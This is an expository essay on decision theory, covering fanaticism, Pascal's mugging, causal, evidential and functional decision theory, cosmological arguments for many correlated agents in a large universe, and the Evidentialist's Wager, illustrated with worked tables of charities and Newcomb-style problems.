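# Choices correlated across a large universe, and whether they make cautious agents fanatical

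## Long shots with huge payoffs, and two ways of weighing a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is uncertain what her options will lead to. One open dispute is whether a tiny chance of an enormous good can be worth more than a modest good for sure. Another is whether an agent should weigh only what her act would cause, or also what it indicates about matters she cannot affect, such as the choices of people who reason as she does. The two disputes are connected in a universe big enough to contain a great many such people, because a single small choice there may be evidence about a vast number of others.

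### Expected value and fanaticism

The standard way to rank risky options is by expected value, the sum of each outcome's moral value multiplied by its probability. A risk-neutral agent ranks options by expected value alone, while a risk-averse agent sometimes prefers a safer option with lower expected value. The table lists charities a donor might have to choose between. All but Charity T come from the essay *Tiny probabilities of great value*. If a gamble fails, it saves nobody.

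| Option | Probability of success | Lives saved on success | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity A | certain | 1 | 1 |
| Charity B | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Charity C | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Charity T | 1 in a trillion | 10 trillion | 10 |
| Charity Z | 1 in 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10 |

Choosing Charity B over Charity A looks sensible, but a risk-neutral donor must also prefer every gamble in the table to saving one person for certain, because each has the same expected value as Charity B. If she gives to Charity Z, she lets someone die in exchange for one chance in a hundred million billion billion of doing any good.

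In general, a gamble with probability *p* of producing value *V* beats a sure value *v* whenever *p* × *V* is greater than *v*, so *V* only has to exceed *v* ÷ *p*. A one-in-a-trillion chance must offer more than a trillion lives to beat one life for sure, and a chance a thousand times smaller must offer a thousand times as many. If there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, no probability above zero is too small for a gamble to beat a sure thing.

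Philosophers call the resulting view fanaticism. It holds that any sure finite good is worse than some tiny probability of a large enough good. Wilkinson observes in *In defence of fanaticism* that a risk-neutral agent would give up even a sure good of a billion lives for a long shot with a large enough payoff. Russell (2021) explains in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that the view combines an idea about value, that some outcomes are extremely good, with an idea about risk, that an absurdly small chance of such an outcome can justify a large sacrifice. Russell illustrates this with Nick Bostrom's 2003 argument about the enormous populations that could one day live in space. On Bostrom's most conservative estimate, cutting the risk of losing that future to a catastrophe by one part in a million million million million does more good than saving a hundred thousand people today.

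Fanaticism is hard to dismiss because it follows from claims that look harmless. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes someone with one year to live, to whom the devil offers ten happy years instead with probability 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. That seems worth taking. The devil then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Ten trades would yield ten billion years with a probability above 99%. After 50,000 trades, the prize is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and the chance of getting any of them is below one in 10²¹. Anyone who rejects that final gamble must either refuse a trade that looks excellent on its own or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

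Beckstead and Thomas, whose work Russell discusses, reached the same conclusion with an argument about distant galaxies. It compares two gambles on Earth. The big gamble yields a huge number of happy lives with probability *p*. The small gamble yields a handful of lives with a much lower probability *q*, in circumstances where the big gamble yields nothing. The big gamble is plainly better. Now suppose that a planet beyond anyone's reach will gain a handful of lives in exactly the circumstances where the big gamble succeeds. Counting both planets, the choice is between probability *p* of a huge number of lives and probability *p* + *q* of a handful. If events that nobody can affect are irrelevant to what one should do, the big gamble must still be better, so one should again accept the devil's trade of a slightly lower chance of a much larger good.

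Russell is not persuaded. He shows that if a lottery can have infinitely many possible outcomes, the unrestricted principle about distant events contradicts other principles that are at least as plausible. A restricted version survives and still supports fanaticism. Russell goes no further than remarking that all the consistent views are "very strange". The argument also assumes that what happens on the far planet is the same whichever gamble the agent takes. An agent who thinks her choice is evidence about choices made there cannot assume this.

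### Pascal's mugging and the usual defences

The best-known case against fanaticism is Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are mathematical shorthand for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion layers tall, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

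The mugger's threat is wildly improbable, but its improbability does not grow as fast as the stakes. On the usual formal versions of Occam's razor, the prior probability of a hypothesis depends on how briefly one can describe it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 has a very brief description. Adding another arrow barely lowers the threat's probability but makes the stakes incomprehensibly larger. Yudkowsky had no solution, though he wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than pay the mugger.

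Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the case into a dialogue with Blaise Pascal, the philosopher who had argued for belief in God from the infinite reward at stake. In the dialogue, all the rewards are finite. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet now in return for many times its contents tomorrow. Pascal allows a 1-in-1,000 chance that the man would return with ten times the money, but when the offer rises to 2,000 times he lowers the odds, since he doubts that the man has such a sum. The mugger then claims to be a visitor from the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite quantity of happiness. Pascal concedes one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has this power and would keep any promise, however extravagant, so the odds no longer fall as the offer rises. The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises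 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives an expected gain of 100 days in exchange for one, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

People who would refuse to hand over their wallets usually give one of three defences. One is to bound utility, which means maximising the expectation of a utility function that rises with value but never exceeds a finite ceiling, instead of maximising expected value itself. If saving one life for certain counts for 1 unit and the ceiling is a million units, a one-in-a-trillion gamble is worth at most a millionth of a unit, however large the prize.

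Others treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Wilkinson traces this proposal to d'Alembert and Buffon in the eighteenth century. The online essay *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* is sympathetic to it but concedes that the threshold remains somewhat arbitrary.

The remaining defence lowers the prior probability that one agent can affect a vast number of people, which keeps that number from dominating the calculation. LessWrong's *Pascal's Mugging* credits the economist Robin Hanson with suggesting that an agent should doubt any hypothesis that gives her unique power over vast numbers of others, in proportion to those numbers. This rule is called the leverage penalty.

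### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

An agent who multiplies values by probabilities must also decide which probabilities to use. According to causal decision theory (CDT), she should judge an act by what it would cause. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), she should judge it by how good she should expect the world to be, given that she performs it. The two theories usually agree, because an act is mostly evidence for what it causes. They can disagree when she deals with someone who thinks as she does.

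Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. They sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and must each cooperate or defect. The payoffs below are in dollars, which stand for utility.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
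| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

Suppose the twin is a near copy of the agent, and whatever the agent does, there is a 99% probability that the twin does the same. A causal decision theorist defects because her choice doesn't affect the twin's, and defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whichever option the twin takes. An evidential decision theorist cooperates because she compares her expected payoffs given each act. If she cooperates, she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If she defects, she expects 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000.

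With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher evidential value whenever the probability of a match exceeds 50.05%, which is far below 99%. When the other person's choice greatly affects the payoff, even a faint correlation matters to an evidential decision theorist.

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), which says an agent should judge an act as the output of a decision procedure that other agents may also be running. They compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but if we imagine one correctly displaying a different sum, we can't consistently imagine the other still displaying 7336. An agent who follows FDT thinks of her own reasoning in the same way. She cooperates because if her reasoning favours cooperating, her twin's does too. When two reasoners match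 imperfectly, the dependence is weaker but does not disappear.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) distinguishes the theories by what the agent holds fixed. A causal decision theorist imagines setting her act from outside, which cuts the link between the act and the disposition that would normally produce it, so the act gives her no evidence about her twin. An evidential decision theorist leaves the link in place and asks what else is likely to be true if she acts this way. A functional decision theorist imagines changing the rule she decides by, and with it every decision that follows from the same rule.

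EDT and FDT therefore lead to the same choice against a twin. They also agree about Newcomb's problem, the puzzle philosophers have mostly argued over in this dispute. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would also take a second box containing $1,000. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, pointed out that the best way to predict someone is to build a replica of her and watch what it does, which makes the predictor another twin.

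| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| Newcomb's problem, both boxes visibly full | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take one box |

EDT and FDT differ in the last two rows. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An agent who follows standard EDT gives up the pleasure of smoking, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. (Some refined versions of EDT avoid this result, but they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.) A functional decision theorist smokes despite the correlation, because the lesion does not run her decision procedure or contain a model of it. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an evidential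 decision theorist takes both boxes, because she can already see the million and leaving the $1,000 behind would give her no new evidence about it. A functional decision theorist leaves the $1,000 anyway, because the predictor fills the box only for people who would.

The difference affects whom an agent should take into account. An evidential decision theorist considers all correlated agents, meaning those who are more likely to make a choice given that she makes it too. A functional decision theorist also considers why the choices match, and disregards matches that are merely statistical.

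CDT has more adherents among specialists. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, and among the 48 decision theorists who gave a view on Newcomb's problem, 73% favoured taking both boxes, the causal answer, and 21% favoured taking one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. Philosophers at large are much more evenly split, at 39% to 31% in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The sample of specialists is small, and a view on one puzzle doesn't quite amount to endorsing a theory, but the specialists clearly lean towards the causal answer. CDT is intuitively appealing because it says an agent should aim, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, for "the good and not just signs of the good". Critics ask why, in that case, people who take one box consistently end up as millionaires, and causal decision theorists reply that the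 predictor has chosen to reward irrationality.

An agent's choice may be correlated with the choices of far more people than a twin in the next room. Leslie (1991) imagined a double of himself in another half of the universe and coined the word "quasi-causing" for what he could ensure there. He could have a bird killed in the other half by throwing a stone in his own. A large enough universe may contain more such doubles than anyone could count, including doubles of a donor deciding between Charity A and a long shot. Her choice is then evidence about what all the donors like her will do, and the number of lives at stake begins to resemble the numbers that muggers quote. The three defences are easiest to understand for an agent facing a single gamble. Do they still hold if her choice is evidence about countless similar choices?

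## How one choice can count many times in a large universe

A donor's choice can count many times only if the universe contains many agents like her and her choice is evidence about theirs. Whether such agents exist is a question for cosmology.

### Why there may be many similar agents

The best-known argument that copies of us exist is in *Many worlds in one* (2001), by the physicists Garriga and Vilenkin. They divide space into regions the size of the observable universe and compare the number of regions with the number of possible histories of a region.

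In classical physics, a region could have infinitely many histories, because we can always describe its past in finer detail. Quantum mechanics limits the detail. We can divide a region's past into small cells of space and time, and sort the possible values of each physical quantity into bins. If the cells or bins are too small, the histories interfere with one another and no longer count as separate alternatives. A finite region with a finite past therefore has finitely many cells and, if physical quantities are bounded, finitely many bins. So the number of possible histories is finite, though enormous. Garriga and Vilenkin estimate that the natural logarithm of this number is at most about 10²⁴⁴, or below 10¹⁵⁰ if the cells are the size of atoms.

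Garriga and Vilenkin take the number of regions to be infinite because of inflation, the theory that the early universe briefly expanded extremely fast. In most models, quantum fluctuations keep some parts of the universe inflating forever. Where inflation stops, it leaves pockets of ordinary space, each infinite on the inside. If there are infinitely many regions and only finitely many histories, every history that the conservation laws permit happens infinitely often. Infinitely many regions then share our exact history up to now, and in infinitely many others Elvis is still alive. They call their argument "far from being a rigorous proof" but think it makes the conclusion plausible.

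An older version of the argument needs less physics. According to *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Ellis and Brundrit assumed in 1979 that the universe is infinite and roughly uniform, and inferred that some distant regions have histories very similar to ours. That similarity may be enough for choices there to be correlated with ours.

Current observations, which bear on the question mainly through the curvature of space, neither establish nor rule out an infinite universe. Positively curved space (a closed universe) is finite, while flat space and negatively curved space (an open universe) are infinite in the simplest case. Cosmologists report curvature as a number with the opposite sign, so it is positive for an open universe, negative for a closed one and zero for flat space. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) combines a large survey of cosmic distances with the cosmic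 microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, and finds a value of 0.0021 ± 0.0011, which is consistent with flat space but leans slightly towards open. Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, leave out the microwave background and find much larger values, between 0.22 and 0.33, but the errors are so wide that flat space is only about two standard deviations away. The preference for an open universe also weakens when they drop the nearer supernovae. Some earlier analyses of the microwave background alone pointed towards a closed universe, but *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) finds no robust evidence of curvature in most of the later measurements.

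Even a perfectly flat universe could be finite, because flat space can join up with itself, like the screen of an arcade game where a ship that leaves on the right comes back on the left. *The Topology of the Universe* (Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2026) reports that three decades of searches have found no definitive sign of such a shape but have excluded only some of the possibilities.

The case for infinity therefore rests mostly on inflation. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) lists many difficulties with the theory, but describes it as the dominant account of the early universe and accepts that it generically predicts endless self-reproduction. One difficulty is that nobody knows how to derive unambiguous predictions from a universe that inflates forever (Janssen 2026, *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*). There are also theoretical arguments that eternal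 inflation can't happen. *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Swampland* (2025) cites Banks's argument that it would need infinitely many independent quantum states, while the entropy of the universe appears to be finite. The handbook also describes working models of eternal inflation, so the question is open.

An infinite universe is thus a serious possibility that follows from leading theories, but no one has confirmed it. A choice can count many times even if the universe isn't infinite, as long as there is a large world, meaning a universe or multiverse big enough to contain very many correlated agents. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, accepts any physical theory that implies a large world, including the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

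### Why a choice is evidence about other choices

Oesterheld explains the link between choices with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike about odd decision problems must each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate, which gives every other participant $2, or defect, which gives the chooser $5. They care only about their own winnings. Defecting earns a participant $5 more whatever the others do, but each participant gets $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects.

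If the other nineteen are exact copies of her in exactly the same circumstances, and they decide deterministically, they will choose as she does. Near copies could choose differently, but small differences, such as a forgotten childhood event or a letter in a different typeface, hardly affect how they reason about the game, so their choices will very probably match hers. As the differences grow, the match becomes less reliable, but her choice is still some evidence about theirs.

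The evidence does not need to be strong. Suppose her cooperating raises the probability that each of the other 19 cooperates by *c*. Cooperating then brings her an expected 19 × $2 × *c*, or $38*c*, and costs her $5, so it is worthwhile if *c* is above about 0.13. With a million other participants, *c* would only have to exceed 0.0000025.

A player's choice can stop being evidence about the other players' choices if she already knows enough about them. In another of Oesterheld's cases, a postal worker who predicts players almost perfectly reads her postcard and tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about what they will do. Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". He thinks people on Earth usually know too much about one another for such reasoning to matter much. A donor knows nothing specific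 about donors in unreachable galaxies, so her own decision is some of the best evidence she has about theirs.

How much someone learns about other people's choices from her own also depends on why she makes it. Someone who bandages her arm because it is bleeding learns nothing about whether people with healthy arms are bandaging theirs. Similarly, a donor who picks a charity because her sister runs it learns little about donors whose sisters don't run charities, but if she picks it after comparing probabilities and lives saved, she learns something about everyone who makes that comparison.

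### The arithmetic

Suppose a million other donors, all beyond our donor's reach, face the same choice as she does between Charity A, which saves one person for certain, and Charity B, which has one chance in 100 of saving 1,000. Charity B saves nine more people in expectation. Call this difference *d*. For each of the other donors, numbered *i*, define

*cᵢ* = P(donor *i* chooses B, given that she chooses B) − P(donor *i* chooses B, given that she chooses A).

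This is her acausal influence on donor *i*, the difference her choice makes to what she should expect of someone she cannot affect causally. If she chooses B instead of A, she should expect *d* more lives saved by her own gift and *cᵢ* × *d* more saved by donor *i*. With *n* other donors, the whole difference between the options according to EDT is

*d* × (1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *cₙ*).

According to CDT it is just *d*, because she causes nothing that the others do.

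Suppose every *cᵢ* is 0.01. For example, each of the others might choose B with probability 0.505 if she does and 0.495 if she doesn't. The expected number of others who choose B is then 505,000 if she chooses it and 495,000 if she doesn't. The factor in brackets is 10,001, so a difference of nine lives becomes a difference of 90,009.

The formula adds up value across the universe, counting a life in another galaxy as much as a life next door. In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) argues that distance makes no moral difference on any plausible moral theory, though he applies this only to moral decisions. Someone planning her own holiday can ignore how her copies' holidays turn out.

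A *c* of 0.01 can stand for two different beliefs. The donor may think that about one donor in a hundred reasons as she does, so she can be almost sure that about 10,000 choices match hers. Or she may think there is a 1% chance that all million reason as she does, and that otherwise none do. The expected number is 10,000 either way, so the formula gives the same answer, but on the second belief she is acting on a 1% chance that any other choice matches hers. Oesterheld thinks the first belief is closer to the truth, so he denies that acting on weak correlations is usually a case of Pascal's mugging. He compares it to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of being blue. Any given ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. The comparison works only to the extent that the correlations are independent.

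If infinitely many donors share the same positive *c*, the sum is infinite, so comparing the options requires a separate principle for ranking infinite totals.

### Agents who tend to do the opposite

Some values of *cᵢ* may be negative. An agent is anti-correlated with the donor if her choice of B makes the agent less likely to choose B. An agent who merely disagrees with her, and gives to Charity A regardless of what she chooses, has a *c* of zero and drops out of the sum. The table shows what happens if some of the million agents have a *c* of 0.01 and the rest have a *c* of −0.01.

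| Correlated donors | Anti-correlated donors | Factor | Advantage of B in expected lives (EDT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 10,001 | 90,009 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 2,001 | 18,009 |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 1 | 9 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | −1,999 | −17,991 |

A large minority of anti-correlated donors shrinks the factor without changing which charity is better. An even split gives the same result as CDT. In the bottom row, the donor should choose the charity that does less good locally, because choosing the better one is evidence that thousands of others choose the worse one. The switch is abrupt, since moving just fifty donors from the correlated side of an even split to the other would reduce the factor to zero.

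So it matters a great deal which group is larger. Wilkinson concedes that cosmology can't settle this and relies on induction instead. The donor knows of at least one agent, herself, who reasons as she does, and probably knows others who reason in fairly similar ways. They may often choose differently, but her choosing something isn't a sign that they won't. She would have to think her own position surprisingly special to suppose that most unseen agents are anti-correlated with her. Oesterheld similarly argues that it would be bizarre for someone who believes that 0.1% of agents cooperate to lower that estimate after learning that one agent, picked at random, cooperates.

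Oesterheld also gives a mathematical limit on anti-correlation. If Ann always does the opposite of Bea, and Bea always does the opposite of Cat, then Ann and Cat always do the same, so three agents can't all be perfectly anti-correlated with one another. More generally, he shows that the covariances between an average agent's choice and everyone else's can't add up to less than −1/4, however many agents there are. When both options are equally likely for everyone, *c* is four times the covariance, so an average agent's *cᵢ* add up to at least −1 and her factor can't be negative. It can be as large as the number of agents.

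Some individuals can still have a negative factor. Suppose the million donors form two camps, and each donor is correlated with her own camp and anti-correlated with the other. A member of the larger camp is in the second row of the table, and a member of the smaller camp is in the fourth. An agent with good evidence that she belongs to a contrarian minority should therefore worry that her factor is negative. For an agent without such evidence, the inductive argument is a reason to expect a positive factor, but it doesn't establish the factor's size.

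### Functional decision theory and near copies

An agent who follows FDT gets a similar sum by asking what would be different if her decision procedure had produced another output. Every exact copy runs the same procedure, so each adds a full *d*. With *m* exact copies elsewhere, the difference between her options is *d* × (1 + *m*). Agents whose choices are only statistically correlated with hers add nothing.

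The theory is less clear about near copies. Yudkowsky and Soares compared the twins to two calculators doing the same sum. If one calculator were working out 6288 + 1048 and the other 6289 + 1048, imagining a wrong answer to the first sum wouldn't determine what to imagine about the second. Near copies' choices may still depend on each other to some degree, but there is no agreed formal account of how much.

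*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* describes two ways of filling this gap. In one version of the theory, the agent imagines intervening on her own algorithm's output and traces what follows, much as a causal decision theorist does with acts. This does not guarantee cooperation between realistic agents whose algorithms are similar but not identical. In the other version, she asks how probable the other algorithm's output is, given the output of her own. The essay favours this version because it secures cooperation. It also brings FDT much closer to EDT, since the agent again uses conditional probabilities like those that define *cᵢ*.

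How much this matters depends on the size of the universe. If Garriga and Vilenkin are right, every agent has infinitely many exact copies, and a functional decision theorist faces vast stakes even if she disregards everyone else. A finite universe might hold a great many near copies of her but no exact ones, in which case her stakes would depend almost entirely on how she treats near copies.

### Cooperating with agents who want other things

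The donors in these examples all want to save lives. Oesterheld is mainly interested in correlated agents who want different things. He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where there is hardly any left. With some effort she could reduce it a little further, a gain of 1 by her own values. The same effort could produce a gain of 100 for agents elsewhere who value art and science, for example. One of those agents may live in a world full of interesting art and miserable people, where she could easily relieve the misery. If the two reason alike, each can treat her own generosity as evidence that the other will be generous too.

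Suppose the choices of *n* agents match perfectly. Each can produce a benefit *u* for her own values, or a benefit *w* for each of *k* agents picked at random from the whole group. If all of them serve their own values, each gets *u*. If all of them help others, each helper has a *k*/*n* chance of picking any given agent, so that agent expects *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *w*, or *kw*. Helping others is therefore better for her whenever *kw* is greater than *u*, a comparison that gives her own values no priority. The size of the population cancels out, because a larger group contains more helpers but each is less likely to pick her. Oesterheld admits that perfect matching is unrealistic and uses it only for illustration.

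Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, adds uncertainty about who else exists. He sorts agents into types according to their values and circumstances. If there are *n* agents, each agent's expected utility is what she produces for herself, plus *n* − 1 times what she expects to receive from one other agent, averaged over the types that other agent might be. When *n* is large, the second part is much larger than the first, so she can ignore what she does for her own values in her own universe.

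Her choice then depends on what types she thinks the other agents are. She has nobody to trade with if she is certain that they all share her type, but she has much to gain from a policy of mutual help if she thinks other types are common and can provide what she values while giving up little. In Treutlein's model, as in the donor's case, an agent's direct effect on the world is a negligible part of the difference between her options.

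### Whether motives already supply the evidence

One objection grants that similar agents choose alike but denies that an agent learns anything new from her own choice. It comes from a defence of EDT in the smoking lesion problem. A smoker can notice her craving before she decides. The craving is evidence that she has the lesion, and once she has taken it into account, lighting a cigarette is no further evidence of it. Oesterheld compares this to a wet lawn, which is no longer evidence of rain to someone who already knows that the sprinkler has been on.

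A critic could say the same about the donor. Before she decides, she notices that she feels drawn to Charity B, and she can infer that her copies do too. If this is all she can learn about them, every *cᵢ* is zero by the time she chooses, and the factor falls to 1.

Wilkinson replies that the two cases differ in what the agents share. Similar agents have similar desires and also respond to them in similar ways. The donor may feel drawn to Charity B but still choose Charity A after thinking about the 99% chance of saving nobody. Her decision is evidence about how her copies resolve the same conflict, and she doesn't have that evidence until she has decided. The smoker's lesion gives her a craving but doesn't affect how she responds to it.

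Wilkinson's reply is convincing for anyone who doesn't know in advance what they will decide. The critic still has a smaller point, that the donor should measure each *cᵢ* after accounting for everything she knows about her own inclinations. Suppose this cuts *c* from 0.01 to 0.001. With a million other donors, the factor is still 1,001. It would be near 1 only if her feelings predicted her choice almost perfectly and she knew that they did, in which case she would have little left to decide.

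### When the added stakes change a decision

Raising the stakes thousands of times usually doesn't change which option a risk-neutral agent prefers, because multiplying the value of every option by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. She preferred Charity B when it was better by nine expected lives, and she still prefers it when it is better by 90,009. If all her options are equally correlated with other people's choices, she can ignore the rest of the universe and decide as a causal decision theorist would.

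The order can change if some options are more strongly correlated than others. Suppose a donor can save ten people by exploiting a quirk of her town's water supply, or two people by following an argument that would occur to any careful donor. Few donors elsewhere face a similar quirk, so suppose that exploiting it is evidence about 1,000 of them, each with a *c* of 0.01. Following the general argument is evidence about a million, with the same *c*. Compared with doing nothing, the first option is worth 10 × 11, or 110 lives, and the second is worth 2 × 10,001, or 20,002. An evidential decision theorist picks the second, although it saves fewer people in her own town. The multiplication is also uneven in Hofstadter's game, where the $2 gifts a participant can expect grow with the number of correlated players, while the $5 she gives up stays the same.

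The factor also matters if the agent's utility is not proportional to value. Wilkinson compares rescuing one person for certain with a spin of a roulette wheel that has one chance in 37 of rescuing 38 people. The spin has the higher expected value. But if an agent's utility is the square root of the number of people saved, the certain rescue is worth 1 to her and the spin only about 0.17. These figures describe the local gamble, which is the risky option as one agent faces it, counting only what she causes. If a million others choose as she does, she is choosing between world-level prospects, the probability distributions over the total value that all the correlated agents produce together. Taking the square root of that total may rank the options differently from taking the square root of the number one agent saves. Wilkinson argues from this that correlated choice makes risk-averse agents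 risk-neutral in practice.

The factor also matters to someone unsure which decision theory is right. Counting the other donors raises the difference between the charities from nine lives to 90,009 under EDT but leaves it at nine under CDT. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that an altruist who gives both theories some credence should therefore act on EDT whenever there are enough correlated agents.

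## Higher stakes as a reason to act on evidential theory

MacAskill and colleagues' argument, the Evidentialist's Wager, is for an altruist who mostly believes CDT but isn't certain of it. They assume that she should hedge between decision theories, weighing how much is at stake according to each and how likely each is to be right. They also assume that she can measure those stakes on a common scale and that many other agents' choices are correlated with hers. If these assumptions are true, she should usually act as an evidential decision theorist would, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct.

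### Moral Newcomb

The main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with lives at stake. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor expected the agent to take only Box B, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take only Box B** | 10 lives | 0 lives |
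| **Take both boxes** | 11 lives | 1 life |

According to CDT, taking both boxes is better by exactly one life, because the contents of Box B are already settled and the dose in Box A saves one more life whatever they are. According to EDT, she should expect to save 9.9 lives (0.99 × 10) if she takes only Box B and 1.1 lives (0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1) if she takes both, so taking only Box B is better by 8.8 lives.

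The simplest way to hedge is to multiply what is at stake on each theory by one's credence in it. Suppose the agent has 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT. The 8.8 lives at stake on EDT then count for 0.088, and the one life at stake on CDT counts for 0.99, so she should take both boxes. The stakes on EDT would have to be more than 11.25 times as large (0.99 ÷ 0.088) to reverse this.

Correlated agents can raise the stakes on EDT. If *n* others face the same problem and her choice shifts the probability of each of their choices by 1%, the stakes on EDT grow by a factor of 1 + 0.01*n*, while the stakes on CDT stay at one life. When *n* is 1,025, the factor is 11.25. The same arithmetic gives the credence in EDT above which she should take only Box B.

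| Other agents, each correlated at 1% | Factor | Credence in EDT needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.2% |
| 100 | 2 | 5.4% |
| 1,025 | 11.25 | 1% |
| 1 million | 10,001 | about 1 in 88,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | about 10¹⁴ | about 1 in 880 trillion |

The last row uses Nick Bostrom's estimate of how many human lives of normal length the Earth could sustain in future. MacAskill and colleagues cite this estimate, along with far larger ones for a future in space or in digital form, to show how many correlated agents there could be. Only some of those people will reason as the agent does or face a similar problem, but about a thousand would be enough.

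The first row shows that many people who hedge in this way should take only Box B even without the correlated agents. That includes someone whose credence in EDT is 21%, the share of specialists who favour one box in Newcomb's problem. In this example, the other agents change the choice only for someone who is nearly certain of CDT.

### Why an agent might hedge

The best evidence for hedging is a pair of cases in which people's intuitions seem to depend on the stakes. In the first, an opaque box contains a million doses of the cure if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a transparent box contains a stick of gum. CDT recommends taking both boxes, but only to gain the gum, and that seems reckless. In the second, the transparent box contains a million doses, and the opaque box contains a million doses and a stick of gum if the predictor expected the agent to take only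 the opaque box. EDT recommends leaving the million visible doses behind to gain the gum, and that seems reckless too. Hedging between the theories supports both reactions, which neither theory does alone. MacAskill and colleagues also report an experiment in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT.

They also describe a case in which the agent, before choosing in Moral Newcomb, can pay $5 to read a book from the year 10,000 that settles which decision theory is correct. Buying it seems sensible with so many lives at stake. Yet according to either theory, she would do better to keep the $5 and make the choice that theory recommends. She has a reason to buy the book only if her uncertainty about the theories should affect what she does.

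These cases are good evidence that stakes should matter, but weaker evidence that the weight given to them should keep growing in proportion to their size, however small the credence. The lower rows of the table depend on the second claim.

Hedging also leads to a regress. To combine EDT and CDT, the agent needs a second-order theory. She should be uncertain about that theory as well, so she needs a third-order theory, and so on. The regress would be harmless if she should hedge under every plausible second-order theory, but under My Favourite Theory she should act on whichever decision theory she finds most probable. If she hedges between hedging and My Favourite Theory, the large stakes again lead her to act on EDT, but they may not if she acts on whichever of those two she finds more probable. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume it has a solution.

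One way to stop the regress is to accept what Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, calls hard externalism about decision theory. On this view, someone who doesn't know which decision theory is true ought to act on the true one, and there is no further rule for dealing with her ignorance. Baker leaves the view for others to develop. It would end the regress at the first step, and so end the Wager, but it would also mean that nobody in Moral Newcomb should pay $5 for the book.

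### A common scale and an evil twin

Stakes are easier to compare between EDT and CDT than between moral theories. EDT and CDT both maximise expected value and differ only in the probabilities they use, so saving a life has the same value under both. Comparing stakes across moral theories is notoriously hard. If a Kantian and a utilitarian disagree about a lie, for example, there is no obvious way to weigh a broken duty against a lost pleasure.

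One could object that this scale unfairly favours EDT. A similar problem arises with total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by the average. If we fix the scale so that the two theories agree about a world with one inhabitant, then in a world of *n* people, a gain of one unit for everyone is worth *n* times as much on the total view. Someone hedging between them would nearly always follow the total view, and some philosophers take this as a reason to reject that scale.

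MacAskill and colleagues reply that correlation can also lower the stakes for EDT. In their Evil Twin case, Box A contains $10,000 for an effective charity, and Box B contains $20,000 for it if a 99% reliable predictor expected the agent to take only Box B. Her evil twin faces the same problem with half the money and always makes the same choice, but he gives his money to an anti-charity, where each dollar cancels the good done by one of hers.

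According to CDT, taking both boxes is better by $10,000, with or without the twin. According to EDT, taking only Box B would be better by $9,600 if she had no twin. With the twin, this advantage falls to $4,800, because the twin's matching choice does $4,800 more harm if she takes only Box B. The Wager now favors acting on CDT, and she should take both boxes unless her credence in EDT is above about 68%.

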